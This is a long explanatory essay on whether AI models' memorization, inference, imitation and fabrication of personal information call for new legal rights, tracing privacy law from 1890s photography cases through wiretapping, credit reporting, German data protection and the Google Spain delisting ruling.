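# Whether AI models' memorization and inference about individuals require new legal rights

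## What large models retain, infer and imitate about people

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models, and related models produce images, sound and video. Developers train them on enormous collections of material, much of it copied from the open web, where people have written a great deal about themselves and each other. A model can therefore output a private person's details. It can also deduce facts about someone that nobody wrote down, and imitate how a particular person writes or talks. Lawyers disagree about whether existing privacy law can deal with these abilities or whether people need new rights.

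Much of the disagreement depends on technical details, which are easier to follow with an invented example. Dana is a nurse. Years ago she was treasurer of a walking club, and the club's newsletter, which is still in an online archive, printed her name next to her mobile number. She also posts under a pseudonym on a health forum, where she has mentioned numb fingers, a hospital infusion every six months and how badly she copes with hot weather, but has never named a diagnosis.

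### How a model comes to hold what it holds

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model starts with arbitrary numbers, called weights, and uses them to assign a probability to every token that might follow a stretch of text. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the weights so that this token would get a slightly higher probability next time. After an immense number of adjustments, the weights encode a good deal about language and the world it describes. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay on copyright, gives the example of "once upon a", after which a model trained on fairy tales will probably rate "time" as the most likely next token. To write a whole answer, the system picks a token, adds it to the text so far and runs the model again. Most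 systems pick with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers.

That process does not create a file on Dana. Yeong illustrates this in *Nature of Data in Pre-Trained Large Language Models* with a model named GPT-Legal, which stores 4,096 numbers for each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, or more than half a billion numbers for the vocabulary alone. The model may split a name like Edward into "ed" and "ward", which also appear in "edit" and "forward". It may follow "Coleman" with "Wong", to complete the name of a Hong Kong tennis player, or with "Street", to complete an address in Singapore, but no table row links "Coleman" to either word. Yeong, who heads the Singapore Academy of Law and writes with Singapore's statute in mind, concludes that a model does not store personal data in the way a database does.

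But Yeong also observes that ChatGPT can give the old home address of Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, without searching the web. Training preserved the link between Lee and the house, whatever form it takes in the weights. So the remark that a model is not a table of records is right about the format, but it establishes little about what the model can output. Whether such weights count as personal data is a separate legal dispute.

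### Memorization

Cooper and Grimmelmann wrote their definitions for copyright lawyers, although most early research on memorization was about privacy. They say a model has memorized a piece of training data when it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. Any means of reconstruction counts, including one that nobody has tried yet. Extraction is narrower and means that a user deliberately gets the model to output memorized text. Regurgitation is any output of memorized text, whatever the user intended, and the term is most useful when nobody was looking for that text.

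Suppose a newcomer to Dana's town asks a chatbot how to join a walking club and receives Dana's mobile number, which the model has retained from the newsletter. This is called regurgitation. It would be extraction if a debt collector typed in the opening lines of the newsletter's contact list repeatedly until the digits appeared. In both cases, the model memorized the number during training, and the number would still be there if nobody had prompted the model for it. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare the situation to Google Books, which holds complete scans of books but permanently withholds some pages from anyone who searches them.

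The definition needs adjusting to fit her case, because a phone number is hardly a "substantial portion" of a newsletter. For privacy purposes, it is sensible to treat the single line that pairs her name with her number as the piece of training data, since that line is enough to do the harm.

An output can be evidence of what a model has memorized if it contains information the prompt didn't supply. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that if you measure a toothpick finely enough and convert its length into letters, you can "find" today's newspaper on it, so perhaps the newspaper should sue the toothpick company. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that in Cowen's story the measuring instructions supply the entire message, whereas a model that has memorized an article continues with words that were not in the prompt. Dana's case shows why their reply is strong. If the prompt contains her name and area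 code but none of the other seven digits of her phone number, a guess has about one chance in ten million of being right, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the model retained the number.

Most of what a model takes from its training data is not memorization in this sense. When researchers gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the name Ann Graham Lotz, it produced a grainy near-duplicate of a photograph from its training set. But when a user asked DALL·E 3 for Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, it produced a recognizable Vader in a scene that no training image contained, which Cooper and Grimmelmann class as generalization. The odds that a model memorizes what the newsletter said about Dana depend partly on how many other sites copied it. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that models seldom memorize text that rarely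 recurs, and that larger models memorize more.

### Inference, imitation and invention

In attribute inference, a model deduces a fact about a person from text or images that do not state it. Unlike memorization, which can only expose what was in the training data, inference works on any text given to the model, including a post written this morning. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes an anonymous commuter who complained online about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the commuter in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns. The researchers then tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles, asking for eight attributes such as age, income and place of birth. The best model's first guess was correct about 85 per cent of the time. The researchers had labelled the profiles themselves, so this figure measures agreement with careful human readers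 more than factual accuracy. The models could still infer personal details after software had stripped them from the text, because slang and context remained.

Models can also infer people's health from their writing. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) surveys research in which models inferred depression, stress and suicidal thoughts this way. A model that reads Dana's forum posts could well answer "probably multiple sclerosis". That answer might be wrong, which would be a different kind of harm. For now, the inference is tied only to a username, but that protection is weakening. AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) can now link pseudonymous accounts to real people at scale, according to research described in *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026). It is not hard to identify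 a nurse who works nights, lives in a certain town and likes long walks.

Inference is also an ordinary product feature. Assistants infer users' interests and circumstances from their chats to tailor their answers, and *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) treats the practice as both central to personalization and a growing privacy risk. A rule against all inference would prohibit many inferences that users want.

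Persona simulation means making a model speak, answer or decide as a particular real person would. *Who are you?* (2026) distinguishes this from a looser use of "persona", in which researchers often have models play invented members of a group, such as forty-year-old nurses, to study how a population might behave. The concern here is copies of actual individuals, which the field calls clones or digital twins. Making one need not involve any training. The prototype in *AI YOU Town* (2026) adds a summary of the person and some approved memories to the model's instructions, and tells the model to answer truthfully if anyone asks whether it is an AI. A former partner with a folder of Dana's emails could make a similar clone of Dana without telling the model to admit that it is an AI.

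A digital twin, a model built to imitate a particular person, can capture someone's style and still predict their answers poorly. *Who are you?* cites an experiment that built twins from more than 500 answers per participant and compared the twins' answers with those the same people later gave. Across 164 outcomes the correlation averaged about 0.20, only modestly better than a model with no information about the individual. A twin may reproduce a woman's jokes and spelling and be close to useless as a guide to whether she would lend her brother money. This inaccuracy limits some uses of twins and makes others worse, because a listener who recognizes the voice has good reason to trust the answer.

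Models can also fabricate statements about real people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model can produce a biography, a date of birth or an allegation that no source contains, because training rewards plausible continuations, which can be false. If a chatbot invents a claim that a hospital dismissed Dana for stealing drugs, the reader cannot tell that the claim has no source, and Dana has no page to ask anyone to take down.

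### The weights and the system around them

A chatbot combines a model with an interface, filters that can block a question or an answer, and often a search tool that fetches documents and adds passages from them to the prompt before the model runs. Many services also save notes on earlier conversations. Personal details can enter an answer through the search tool or the saved notes, even if the model did not learn them in training.

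Two recent cases show how hard it is to tell why an AI system gives out a particular person's phone number. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre*, reported in the newspaper La Nación on a man named Fernando who received at least eight calls or messages between August and October from customers of cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies, after Gemini and ChatGPT had given out his number by mistake. Monitor's *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*, a Slovene reprint of a report by Eileen Guo of MIT Technology Review, opens with a Reddit user who for about a month got calls from strangers looking for a lawyer, a designer or a locksmith, apparently sent by Google's AI. A wrong number like these could be memorized text, a misreading of a web page the system had just fetched, or invented digits that happen to belong to somebody, and the person receiving the calls cannot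 tell which.

A web page or a saved note can be found, corrected and deleted. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can cleanly locate and remove one item from a model's weights, and that the dependable way to take out a training document is to train a new model without it. Even then, the new model might produce something similar. Filtering the output costs far less than retraining. A filter could stop Dana's number from reaching users, but it would leave the weights unchanged, and whether that would satisfy a law that calls for erasure is an open question.

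Saved notes can also expose private information. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a security study, cites experiments in which researchers recovered such information from an AI agent's memory by sending it queries. The responsible company may not be the one that trained the model, since another firm often runs the chatbot, and a hospital or a bank may have attached its own documents.

### Some legal vocabulary

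A statute is a law passed by a legislature. A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence or defamation, for which the injured person can sue. American judges developed most torts case by case, state by state. The main European law on personal data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied directly in every European Union member state since 2018.

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...", meaning a living human being and not a company. This clearly covers Dana's phone number, and Staab and colleagues note that it also covers inferred traits such as location or income, because someone could combine them to identify a person. The definition may change, as the European Commission has proposed a package of amendments to EU digital law called the Digital Omnibus. But White reported in October 2026, in *EU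 member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that the member states' governments had agreed to keep the present definition as they entered negotiations over the final text.

Whoever decides why and how to process personal data is a controller and carries the main duties. In Dana's case, the controllers might be the club that printed the newsletter, the developer that copied it for training and the company that runs the chatbot. She has a right of access, which lets her learn what each controller holds about her and get a copy. She also has a right to have errors corrected and a right to have her data erased, with exceptions such as for some research. Health data are a special category with stricter protection. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) criticizes the right to correction as a tool for systems built on records, because it depends on somebody being able to locate the error.

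The United States has no general federal statute of this type. *Hubble* (2025), a study of memorization, cites laws for particular sectors and state statutes such as the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which give people similar rights. US law also recognizes privacy torts, including a claim against someone who appropriates another person's name or likeness.

### What "a new right" can mean

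People who call for a new right may want quite different things. A court can apply an existing right to new facts. For example, a judge might hold that the tort of appropriation covers a chatbot that answers as a real person, and would probably say that the law had not changed. A legislature can clarify an existing right or add a remedy to it. It could specify that the right to erasure covers a model's weights, or let people whose rights were violated claim a fixed sum without proving financial loss.

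The law can also create a new right, such as a right that no one infer an illness from a person's lawfully public posts, regardless of how the inference is used. A doctor who reads those posts and privately guesses the person's condition has probably committed no wrong that a court would recognize.

The line between extending existing law and creating new rights is blurry, and a court that extended an old tort far enough could give Dana more protection than a weak statute would. Still, the ambiguity causes disputes between people who agree on substance. A lawyer who insists that privacy law needs no new rights may be content for judges to extend the torts to AI, and that may be all that a campaigner for "new rights" was asking for.

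## New rights after photography and the telephone, 1890 to 1968

American judges and legislators have twice had to decide whether a new device called for a new right, first with the camera and then with the telephone. Much of the law that a lawyer can now try to use over a chatbot dates from those two disputes. In both cases, the older law protected people against someone they had dealt with or someone who had broken in, but the new device let a stranger harm them without any dealings or break-in.

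### The snapshot and the older cases

Early photographers needed their subjects to sit for them, and a court could treat the sitting as a contract with an implied promise not to sell copies to strangers. An English judge did so in 1888, in *Pollard v. Photographic Co.*, for a woman whose photographer had displayed her portrait. When the judge asked about a photographer who took a picture secretly, her lawyer conceded that there would be no contract to enforce.

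Two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, reprinted that exchange in *The Right to Privacy* (Warren and Brandeis, 1890), an article for the Harvard Law Review. By then cameras could photograph people without their knowledge, and newspapers had made a business of household gossip. None of the usual legal claims covered these intrusions. Libel covered damage to reputation, which a flattering portrait does not cause. Courts did not compensate hurt feelings unless the defendant had also committed some other legal wrong. Contract and breach of confidence bound only those who had made a promise or accepted a trust.

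Warren and Brandeis argued that judges had already enforced a right to privacy for decades under other names, rather than asking a legislature for a new one. One of their main examples was *Prince Albert v. Strange* (1849). Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made etchings for their own pleasure, and a workman made extra copies. A man named Strange acquired them and planned an exhibition and a printed catalogue. The court stopped both. Copyright cannot explain the ban on the catalogue, because it stops people copying a picture but not describing it. Warren and Brandeis also imagined a husband who notes in his diary that he and his wife ate apart one evening. They argued that nobody may publish the page or the fact it records, so the courts must have been protecting the domestic fact and the man's peace of mind more than the writing. They traced this protection to a principle of "inviolate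 personality", and took a name for the right, "to be let alone", from Judge Thomas Cooley's treatise on torts.

Warren and Brandeis admitted that the judges in those cases had mostly said they were protecting property or punishing a breach of trust, so the general right to privacy was Warren and Brandeis's own reading. Richards and Solove (2010), in *Prosser's Privacy Law*, call it ingenious, and also see in it an effort by the elites of the day to shield their reputations from the masses. But at least one American court had already used the word "privacy". In 1881 Michigan's highest court upheld a claim by a woman whose doctor had let a young man with no medical training watch her give birth. The court said she had a legal right to privacy in her home at such a time, but it labelled the wrong "deceit".

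The right that Warren and Brandeis described did not stop anyone from publishing a matter of public interest. It ended once people published the facts themselves or consented to publication, although circulating something privately for a restricted purpose did not count as publication. Neither truth nor the absence of malice was a defence. A successful plaintiff could collect damages for hurt feelings and occasionally obtain an injunction, a court order to stop. Under this right, Dana, the nurse in the invented example, would have an arguable claim over a phone number that her club printed for its members. She would have a very weak claim over posts she put on an open forum herself, whatever somebody deduced from them.

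### A refusal in New York and a statute

California adopted part of the idea in 1899, when it made it illegal to publish a resident's portrait without written consent. Richards and Solove call the statute ineffective, and the state repealed it in 1915.

Abigail Roberson was a teenager in Rochester who had sat for studio photographs. A milling company obtained her likeness and printed it under the words "Flour of the Family" on about 25,000 advertisements, which went up in stores, warehouses and saloons. People who recognized her jeered at her. She took to her bed with what her complaint called a severe nervous shock, and sued for $15,000 and an injunction.

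The lower courts allowed Roberson's claim over the use of her portrait in advertising to proceed, but the Court of Appeals of New York rejected it by four votes to three in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co.* (1902). Chief Judge Alton Parker found no decision that had enforced a right to privacy. Unlike Warren and Brandeis, he read the English cases as cases about property and trust. Libel law did not help Roberson because the portrait was a good one. Parker worried most that the principle would have no clear limit. A court that forbade a portrait would also have to forbid a description in words, then a comment on someone's looks or habits, then the same comment from a neighbour in conversation. Warren and Brandeis had excluded most spoken gossip and anything of public interest, but Parker did not think a court could keep to such limits. He wrote that a legislature could well ban the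 use of people's pictures in advertising, because a statute would apply only to the cases it named.

Judge John Gray dissented. He would tolerate strangers taking photographs as an unavoidable part of modern life, but he objected to their using the pictures for profit. He thought it extraordinary that a court would stop a man from printing someone's private letter but let him use a woman's face to sell flour.

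*The Roberson Privacy Controversy* (Kornstein, 2006) describes how the outcry over the ruling led Judge Denis O'Brien, one of the four in the majority, to publish an article defending it. O'Brien, too, told critics to go to the legislature, which acted at its next session. Since 1903, New York law has made it a misdemeanor to use a person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent, and has let the person sue for damages and an injunction. A century later, Kornstein called this statute the state's main, if not only, source of privacy law. Plaintiffs now also invoke it against AI products.

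The statute did not help Roberson, who had already lost her case. Parker, who wrote the opinion against her, ran for president in 1904, complained about photographers and claimed a right to put his hands in his pockets without being photographed. Roberson wrote to remind him that he had no such right under his own opinion, and the New York Times published her letter on its front page.

### Georgia's court goes the other way

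The next case also began with an advertisement, in which an insurance company ran two photographs side by side in an Atlanta newspaper. One showed the artist Paolo Pavesich above a statement, presented as his, that he had bought a policy while healthy and now drew dividends. The other showed a sickly, badly dressed man who had not bought insurance. Pavesich had no policy with the company and had never agreed to appear in the advertisement.

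The Supreme Court of Georgia, in *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co.* (1905), had no statute to apply and only the thin precedents available to the New York judges. It held unanimously that Pavesich could sue for invasion of privacy. Justice Cobb wrote for the court that judges must leave cases that are new in principle to lawmakers, but must apply existing principles to cases that are new only in their facts. He counted privacy among the existing principles, citing sources that included natural law, the Roman remedies for insult, the English offence of eavesdropping and the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.

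Cobb agreed with Parker about what the earlier cases had decided and conceded that none before 1890 had rested on a right of privacy. The two courts therefore differed over what judges may do when a principle seems implicit but no one has yet stated it. Cobb thought the New York majority had unknowingly given in to professional caution, and he predicted that lawyers would one day marvel at its decision. Richards and Solove's survey suggests that most American courts eventually followed Georgia.

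The court also held that someone who accepts publicity for one purpose has not accepted it for every purpose. An artist who exhibits paintings accepts criticism of the work but does not agree to appear in an insurance advertisement. This rule helps Dana more than Warren and Brandeis's does, because it leaves room to object when others put a lawful publication to a new use. The court allowed Pavesich's libel claim as well, because friends who knew he had no policy would think he had lied. Libel law, which is much older than the camera, was enough to deal with a company that attributed invented words to a real person.

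### The right of publicity and Prosser's four torts

Recognition spread slowly. By Richards and Solove's count, fifty years after the Harvard article, courts in twelve states had accepted a right of privacy and legislatures in two more had enacted one, leaving 34 states without one. Most successful claims concerned pictures in advertisements, whereas Warren and Brandeis had been thinking of gossip columns. Cases closer to their concern came later. In 1927 Kentucky's highest court ruled against a man who had put up a sign announcing that a Dr. Morgan owed him $49.67. In 1931 a California court let a former prostitute sue over a film about her past life and her trial for murder.

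In *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.* (1953), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court applying New York law, held that people have a right in the publicity value of their photographs, which they can grant exclusively to someone else. One chewing-gum company had paid baseball players for the exclusive use of their photographs, and a rival had used some of the same players' photographs anyway. The rival argued that a player's only legal interest in a picture was the one protected by the 1903 statute, a personal right not to suffer hurt feelings. A player could waive that right but not transfer it, so the first company had bought nothing that a competitor could infringe. Judge Jerome Frank rejected this argument and suggested calling the new right a "right of publicity". He reasoned that actors and ball players are not hurt by seeing their faces in advertisements, but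 would feel sorely deprived if nobody paid them. Only two of the three judges recognized the new right. Chief Judge Swan would have held the rival liable only for inducing players to break their contracts.

Courts created the right of publicity without legislation. Roberson wanted her picture taken down, whereas this right gives its owner something to sell, and the plaintiff that established it was a company. It is worth a lot of money to a singer with a famous voice but little to a nurse whose former partner makes a chatbot of her.

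By 1960 there were more than three hundred privacy cases, and they did not add up to a single idea. William Prosser, dean of the law school at Berkeley and the leading American writer on torts, sorted them into four wrongs in an article called *Privacy*:

1. intrusion on someone's solitude or private affairs;
2. public disclosure of embarrassing private facts;
3. publicity that puts someone in a false light;
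4. appropriation of someone's name or likeness for the defendant's advantage.

Prosser thought that the four privacy torts had almost nothing in common except that each interfered with what Cooley called the right "to be let alone." He placed the right of publicity under the fourth tort, appropriation of a person's name or likeness, although he accepted that the right of publicity protects income and that appropriation protects feelings.

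Prosser's four privacy torts became law partly because he kept repeating them. He wrote the standard textbook and drafted the relevant part of the Restatement, a summary of judge-made law that courts treat as close to authoritative. Richards and Solove note that New Hampshire's highest court adopted the four torts in 1964, relying on his textbook, and that his casebook cited New Hampshire as authority for them in 1967.

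Richards and Solove credit Prosser with making privacy a respectable subject and blame him for stopping its growth. The general principle of 1890 had let courts handle cases as different as a debt notice and a film. Once judges had Prosser's list of four torts, they stopped adding to it, and no new privacy tort has appeared since his death in 1972. The list omitted breach of confidence, which would have bound people who receive private information. Richards (2011), in *The Limits of Tort Privacy*, finds an earlier fault. Warren and Brandeis aimed their tort at the press and at emotional injury from true, embarrassing stories, so it is poorly suited to later problems. Collecting ordinary facts about a person, or deducing a new one from them, fits awkwardly at best into any of Prosser's four torts.

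The charge against Prosser is only partly fair. He distrusted a vague right of privacy because it let plaintiffs avoid the defences that libel law had developed over centuries, above all truth, and gave judges a power of censorship. The Supreme Court soon had similar concerns. In *Time, Inc. v. Hill* (1967) it required false-light plaintiffs to show that the publisher knew a story was false or was reckless about it, and in 1975 it barred liability for true press reports of information in public records. Those rulings would also have limited a single broad right of privacy. The right might not have spread without someone to organize it. By Prosser's count in 1964, judges in 31 states and the District of Columbia recognized at least some of the four torts, and four more states had statutes.

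### The wire outside the house

Anyone with access to a telephone wire can listen to calls without entering the house. In the 1920s, federal agents listened in on Roy Olmstead, who ran a large bootlegging business in Seattle. They attached taps in the streets near the suspects' homes and in the basement of an office building, and listened for months. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". Olmstead's case raised the question of whether wiretapping was a search or seizure.

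In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that federal agents had not violated the Fourth Amendment by wiretapping Olmstead's phone. The agents had not trespassed on his property or taken any papers, and according to the National Constitution Center, the majority held that a violation required a physical examination of a person, a home or belongings. The Court allowed the evidence even though wiretapping was a crime in many states, including Washington, where the agents were working, according to the Bill of Rights Institute's *Olmstead v. United States*.

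Brandeis, by then a justice, dissented. He claimed against the government the same right to be let alone that he had claimed against newspapers thirty-eight years earlier. He argued that the amendment had to secure at least as much privacy in the age of the telephone as the founders had enjoyed without one. He also wrote that the government might some day reproduce private papers in court without taking them out of the drawer, and that science might find ways of exploring beliefs and emotions a person had never expressed. No other passage of the period comes as close to describing attribute inference, but it was not binding because it was in a dissent.

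Six years later, Congress passed the Communications Act of 1934, which prohibited intercepting a call and divulging its contents. Milestone Documents' *Louis D. Brandeis* overstates the act's effect by describing it as outlawing wiretapping. The Supreme Court ruled in 1937 that federal prosecutors could not use wiretap evidence at trial. But the Justice Department came to read the act as permitting taps as long as nobody passed the contents outside the government, and federal agents went on tapping for decades.

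In 1967 the U.S. Supreme Court abandoned *Olmstead*'s trespass rule in *Katz v. United States*. FBI agents suspected Charles Katz of phoning in bets across state lines, and recorded his calls with a device attached to the outside of a public phone booth, without tapping the line. An appeals court upheld his conviction because nothing had physically entered the booth. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Fourth Amendment protects people and not places, but the test that later courts adopted came from a separate opinion by Justice John Marshall Harlan. According to Teaching American History's *Katz v. US*, the test requires that the person actually expected privacy and that society is prepared to accept that expectation as reasonable. A caller who shuts the booth door and pays the toll meets both requirements, but people who talk in the open do not, because anyone nearby can hear them.

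Justice Hugo Black objected that the Court was rewriting the amendment, according to the summary of his dissent in the National Constitution Center's *Constitution 101 Resources*. His complaint resembles Parker's in 1902, and it has some force, since "reasonable expectation of privacy" appears nowhere in the text. The test also has a more practical weakness. People's reasonable expectations depend partly on what watchers already do, so surveillance that becomes common enough can weaken the protection against it. In 2012 the Court gave the amendment's protection a firmer basis when it declared in *United States v. Jones* that *Katz* had added to the old trespass rule rather than replacing it. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so it would give Dana no claim against a company that fed her posts to a model.

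The federal wiretap law of 1968 applied to private parties as well as police. The majority in *Katz* had observed that a judge could have authorized the surveillance if the agents had asked, and Congress now set out how police must get a judge's approval before listening in. Anyone else who intercepted a call without the consent of at least one person on the line committed a crime. Victims could sue and collect at least $1,000 without proving any loss, so they did not have to put a dollar value on hurt feelings, a difficulty that had troubled judges since *Roberson*.

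### How long each right took

In New York, the legislature acted less than a year after the judges refused to recognize a right to privacy. On wiretapping, refusal and response passed from the Supreme Court to Congress, back to the Court and back to Congress over forty years. Georgia fits this pattern less well, because its legislature had not rejected such a right and its court was responding to the judges in New York.

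The scope of the new right depended on whether a legislature or a court created it. New York's legislature gave advertisers a clear rule, which was to get written consent, but for a century its statute reached little beyond advertising and trade. The Georgia justices recognized a right without clear limits. This uncertainty alarmed Prosser, but it also let courts in other states apply the same idea to a debt notice and a film, which legislators responding to flour posters would not have thought to cover.

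The difference in speed is probably because one harm was easier to see than the other. Roberson's face was on posters in saloons around town, and newspaper readers could easily imagine a daughter in her place. A wiretap works only if its target doesn't know about it, and the first person to challenge one in the Supreme Court was a bootlegger. Two episodes are too few to establish a rule, but some harms from AI models are visible to the person affected, like the poster, and others are hidden, like the wiretap. If a stranger calls Dana to ask about the walking club, she knows something is wrong. If an insurer uses a model to guess her diagnosis from her posts and raises her premium, she may never learn that she has grounds to complain.

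## New rights after databases, search engines and phone tracking, 1970 to the present

In 1970, Congress took up a problem like Dana's insurance premium. American credit bureaus kept files on people's debts, and some also sent investigators to ask neighbours about an applicant's drinking or marriage. Banks, employers and insurers bought the reports, and the people they turned down seldom learned that a report existed. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that rejected someone or charged them more because of a report had to say so and name the bureau. The person could learn the substance of the file and dispute mistakes. The bureau had to look into the dispute and stop reporting most negative information after seven years.

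In return, the Act protected the bureaus from most lawsuits for defamation or invasion of privacy over what people discovered in this way, unless the bureau had acted with malice or meant to injure them. Americans therefore gained a right to correct their files but lost part of an older right to sue over them. The notice requirement was probably the most useful part, since it told people about a harm they could not otherwise see, but it applies only if somebody buys a report. If an insurer ran its own model over Dana's forum posts without buying a report, the Act would probably not require it to tell her anything.

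### Fair information practices

In 1972 a committee appointed by Elliot Richardson, the US secretary of health, education and welfare, began to study how computers were changing the records kept about people. Its members included Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who had written ELIZA, one of the first chatbots. By their own account, most of the members probably felt no urgency at first, but they changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses. They concluded in the department's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973) that individuals were losing control over how organizations used information about them, and that existing law protected them poorly.

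The committee proposed five rules, which lawyers now call fair information practices. Nobody should keep a secret system of records about people. Individuals should be able to find out what information an organization holds about them and how it uses that information, correct it, and prevent its use for a new purpose without their consent. Record keepers should make sure their records are reliable enough for the intended use and guard against misuse. The committee wanted Congress to impose these rules on all automated systems of personal data, public and private, with criminal penalties and a right to sue.

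The committee also worried that companies and agencies would use the Social Security number to assemble dossiers from scattered fragments, though it added that this was harder than most laymen realized. That difficulty was reasonable reassurance in 1973, but it offers little now that AI agents can link a pseudonymous account to a named person.

Congress enacted the rules the following year, but only for the federal government. Creative Computing (1976), a magazine for computer hobbyists, explained that agencies now had to tell people under what authority they were asking for information and how they would use it, and let people inspect and correct their records. Senators had wanted to cover private companies too, but the final Privacy Act of 1974 set up a commission to study them instead. The Act covers only records that an agency looks up by a person's name or number, and agencies may share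 those records for any "routine use" they have announced, so long as it is compatible with the original purpose. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that a pilot, Stanmore Cooper, could not recover damages under the Act for his distress after one federal agency told another that he had HIV, much as plaintiffs before 1890 had failed to recover for hurt feelings.

People who had a right to see their files did not always use it. EDP Analyzer (1975), a newsletter for computer managers, reported that under IBM's privacy programme relatively few employees asked for their folders after learning that they could.

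The West German state of Hesse passed a data protection act in 1970, and the American committee that wrote the five rules had read a Swedish committee's report before it finished its own. Sweden passed the first national statute in May 1973, according to the blogger poklaszlo (2023) in *The birth of informational self-determination*. The IT Law Wiki therefore overstates the rules' influence when it calls them the basis of all later codes on collecting information.

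### The census judgment

West Germany planned a census for 1983. The census law required everyone to answer or face a fine, and the questions covered religion, income source, the journey to work, rent and heating. The law also let officials use the answers to correct the civil registers, and pass individual answers without names to ministries and town halls. Many people boycotted the census (Frohman, *Only Sheep Let Themselves Be Counted*), and others challenged the law in the constitutional court.

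The complainants first relied on specific constitutional rights, including the inviolability of the home. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) rejected that argument because the provision stops officials from entering a home, and asking about its heating on a form is not entering it. The majority in *Olmstead* had reasoned similarly about telephone wires and gone no further. The German judges could consider broader rights because their constitution also guarantees human dignity and the free development of the personality. Earlier decisions had built a "general right of personality" on those two clauses, and the judges said those decisions had not settled everything the right covers.

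The Court then reasoned that computers can store facts about a person indefinitely, retrieve them in seconds and combine them with other data into a profile that the person cannot see or check. In its view, people who cannot tell what others know about them will hesitate to do anything unusual. They may stay away from a demonstration if they expect the authorities to record who came, and a democracy needs citizens who take part. The Court therefore concluded that the constitution must give individuals the power, in principle, to decide on the disclosure and use of their personal data, and called this the right to informational self-determination.

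The judges presented the claim about hesitant citizens as common sense, without citing a study. Their other main point relies less on assumption. They said that a fact's sensitivity depends on how it can be used and what it can be combined with, so no personal data is insignificant when it can be processed automatically. Dana's remark about hot weather is trivial until a model combines it with her remarks about numb fingers and six-monthly infusions.

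The Court immediately set limits on the right. Information about a person also reflects the society around them, so it does not belong to the individual alone. Parliament may restrict the right for an overriding public interest, if it does so proportionately and in a clear statute. The judges upheld most of the census on this basis but required better safeguards, such as early anonymization. They struck down the transfers of census data to registers, ministries and town halls, partly because people who expect their answers to be passed on will not answer truthfully.

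By the 1990s several European countries had differing data protection statutes. The European Union adopted Directive 95/46 in 1995 to bring them into line and let data move between member states. Its definition of personal data set no minimum level of sensitivity, consistent with the German court's view that no data are trivial. Its rules on access, correction and purpose resembled the American committee's, and it bound companies as well as governments. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights later listed data protection as a right separate from respect for private life. In 2018 the GDPR replaced the Directive but kept its basic definition of personal data, and lawyers now disagree about whether a model's weights meet that definition.

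### Google Spain

In 1998 the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia printed two notices that named Mario Costeja González in connection with a property auction to recover social security debts. In 2010 a Google search for his name still led to both pages, although the matter had ended years earlier. He complained to Spain's data protection agency about the newspaper and Google. The agency rejected the complaint against the newspaper, which had printed the notices on official orders, and upheld the one against Google. Google challenged the decision in court, and the Spanish judges asked the European Court of Justice how to apply a directive that was older than Google's search engine.

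In *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the European Court of Justice derived a new right from an old text. Google argued that it did not process personal data because its software treats every page alike, without identifying which ones concern people. The Court found that a search engine collects, stores, organizes and discloses data, all of which count as processing under the Directive, and held that it makes no difference whether the operator distinguishes personal data from the rest. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that trains a model on the whole open web without separating out the names.

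Google also argued that it could not be a controller of pages that other people had written. The Court held that Google was a controller because it decides why and how its own search engine works. Digital Watch's *Google Spain SL and Google Inc. v. Agencia Española* records that the Court disagreed on this point with its Advocate General, who gives an independent opinion before the judges rule.

The Court reasoned that Google had a duty that the newspaper did not because a search on a person's name does a harm of its own. It gives any stranger a structured overview of the person's life, from pieces that would otherwise have been very hard to connect. The newspaper might also have a defence that Google lacked, because the Directive made exceptions for journalism.

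The Court based the remedy on two existing rights, one to have data erased when their processing breaks the Directive and one to object to processing. The Directive said that data must be adequate, relevant and not excessive for their purpose, and must not be kept in identifiable form longer than necessary. The Court reasoned that true information, lawfully published, can stop meeting these requirements as time passes. The person does not have to show any harm. The European Commission had supported Costeja on the earlier points, but it argued that wanting to be forgotten did not by itself give him a right.

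Costeja won, and the pages stayed on the newspaper's site. The Court said that a person's rights generally override both the search company's profits and the public's interest in finding the page by searching the person's name, unless the public's interest is stronger for a reason such as the person's role in public life. Critics objected that this gave too little weight to freedom of expression and left a company to judge the public interest.

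Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* records 1,728,375 requests between May 2014 and February 2025. In the years for which Google sorted the requesters, about nine in ten requests came from private individuals. Google removed 51.3 per cent of the links it reviewed. In Poland, requests rose from about 13,800 in 2024 to nearly 24,200 in 2025, according to Polskie Radio.

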